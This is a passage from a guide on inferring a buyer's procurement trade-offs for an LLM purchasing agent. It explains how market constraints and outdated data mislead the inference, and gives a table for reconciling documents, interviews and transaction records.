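A powerful supplier can have a similar effect. Suppose the only large carton maker in the region insists on payment after 30 days. Every past contract has that term, so an LLM might conclude that the buyer doesn't care about credit. It would then predict the next contract correctly. If a second supplier arrives that would agree to 60 days, the agent doesn't ask for the longer term, and the buyer loses credit worth 2.5 cents a carton.

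*Public Transit Bus Procurement* reports that American transport agencies buy buses mainly from a few domestic makers, and that the fuel economy of those buses doesn't respond to fuel prices. This may be because the agencies had few suitable buses to choose from, but a model that saw only the purchases might infer that they don't care about fuel costs.

Markets also change after the last recorded decision. In the spring, the carton buyer was right to accept €1.12 and refuse €1.16, because its alternative cost €1.14. Suppose another supplier offers €1.08 on the same terms in the autumn. An agent that still uses the old limit could sign at €1.13 and overpay by five cents a carton, even if it scored perfectly on the spring decisions. Testing with a later cut-off won't reveal this error until the company has made some decisions in the new market, so the agent needs current offers as well as a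 good test score.

### Acting on the results

The company can now compare what the documents, the interview and the transactions imply about each trade-off. The next step depends on which of them agree.

| Pattern | Possible reasons | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | A stable objective, or a shared habit or old market | Use the figure, but check current offers and ask what has changed |
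| Documents and interview agree; transactions differ | Options that barely varied, an unrecorded reason or a departure from policy | Compare trade-off rates over the same ranges, then ask about specific awards |
| Interview and transactions agree; documents differ | An outdated or unused policy | Show the evidence to whoever can change the policy, and follow the written rule until then |
| Documents and transactions agree; interview differs | New information, a misjudgement or a reason to exaggerate | Show the manager the awards and date any new fact |
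| All three differ | Different products, periods or ranges | Separate the records, and leave the trade-off to a person if the conflict remains |
| Transactions can't settle it | An issue that never varied, such as quality among approved suppliers | Use the interview and test it with new choices |

Agreement between the interview and the transactions is weaker evidence when the interviewed manager also made the awards, because the manager may simply be recalling those decisions.

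When the sources disagree, the tester can save time by checking only the past decisions where they imply different winners. Suppose the documents and the manager value delivery one day sooner at 0.8 cents, while later awards suggest 0.3 cents. When one bid is five days faster than another, the two rates favor different bids only if the faster one costs between 1.5 and 4 cents more. If the records contain three such tenders and the manager chose the slower bid each time, the interviewer should ask why. A move to a larger warehouse would support using the lower rate for new orders. If the manager avoided the faster supplier because its cartons had jammed, the rate would need to be estimated again with reliability in the table.
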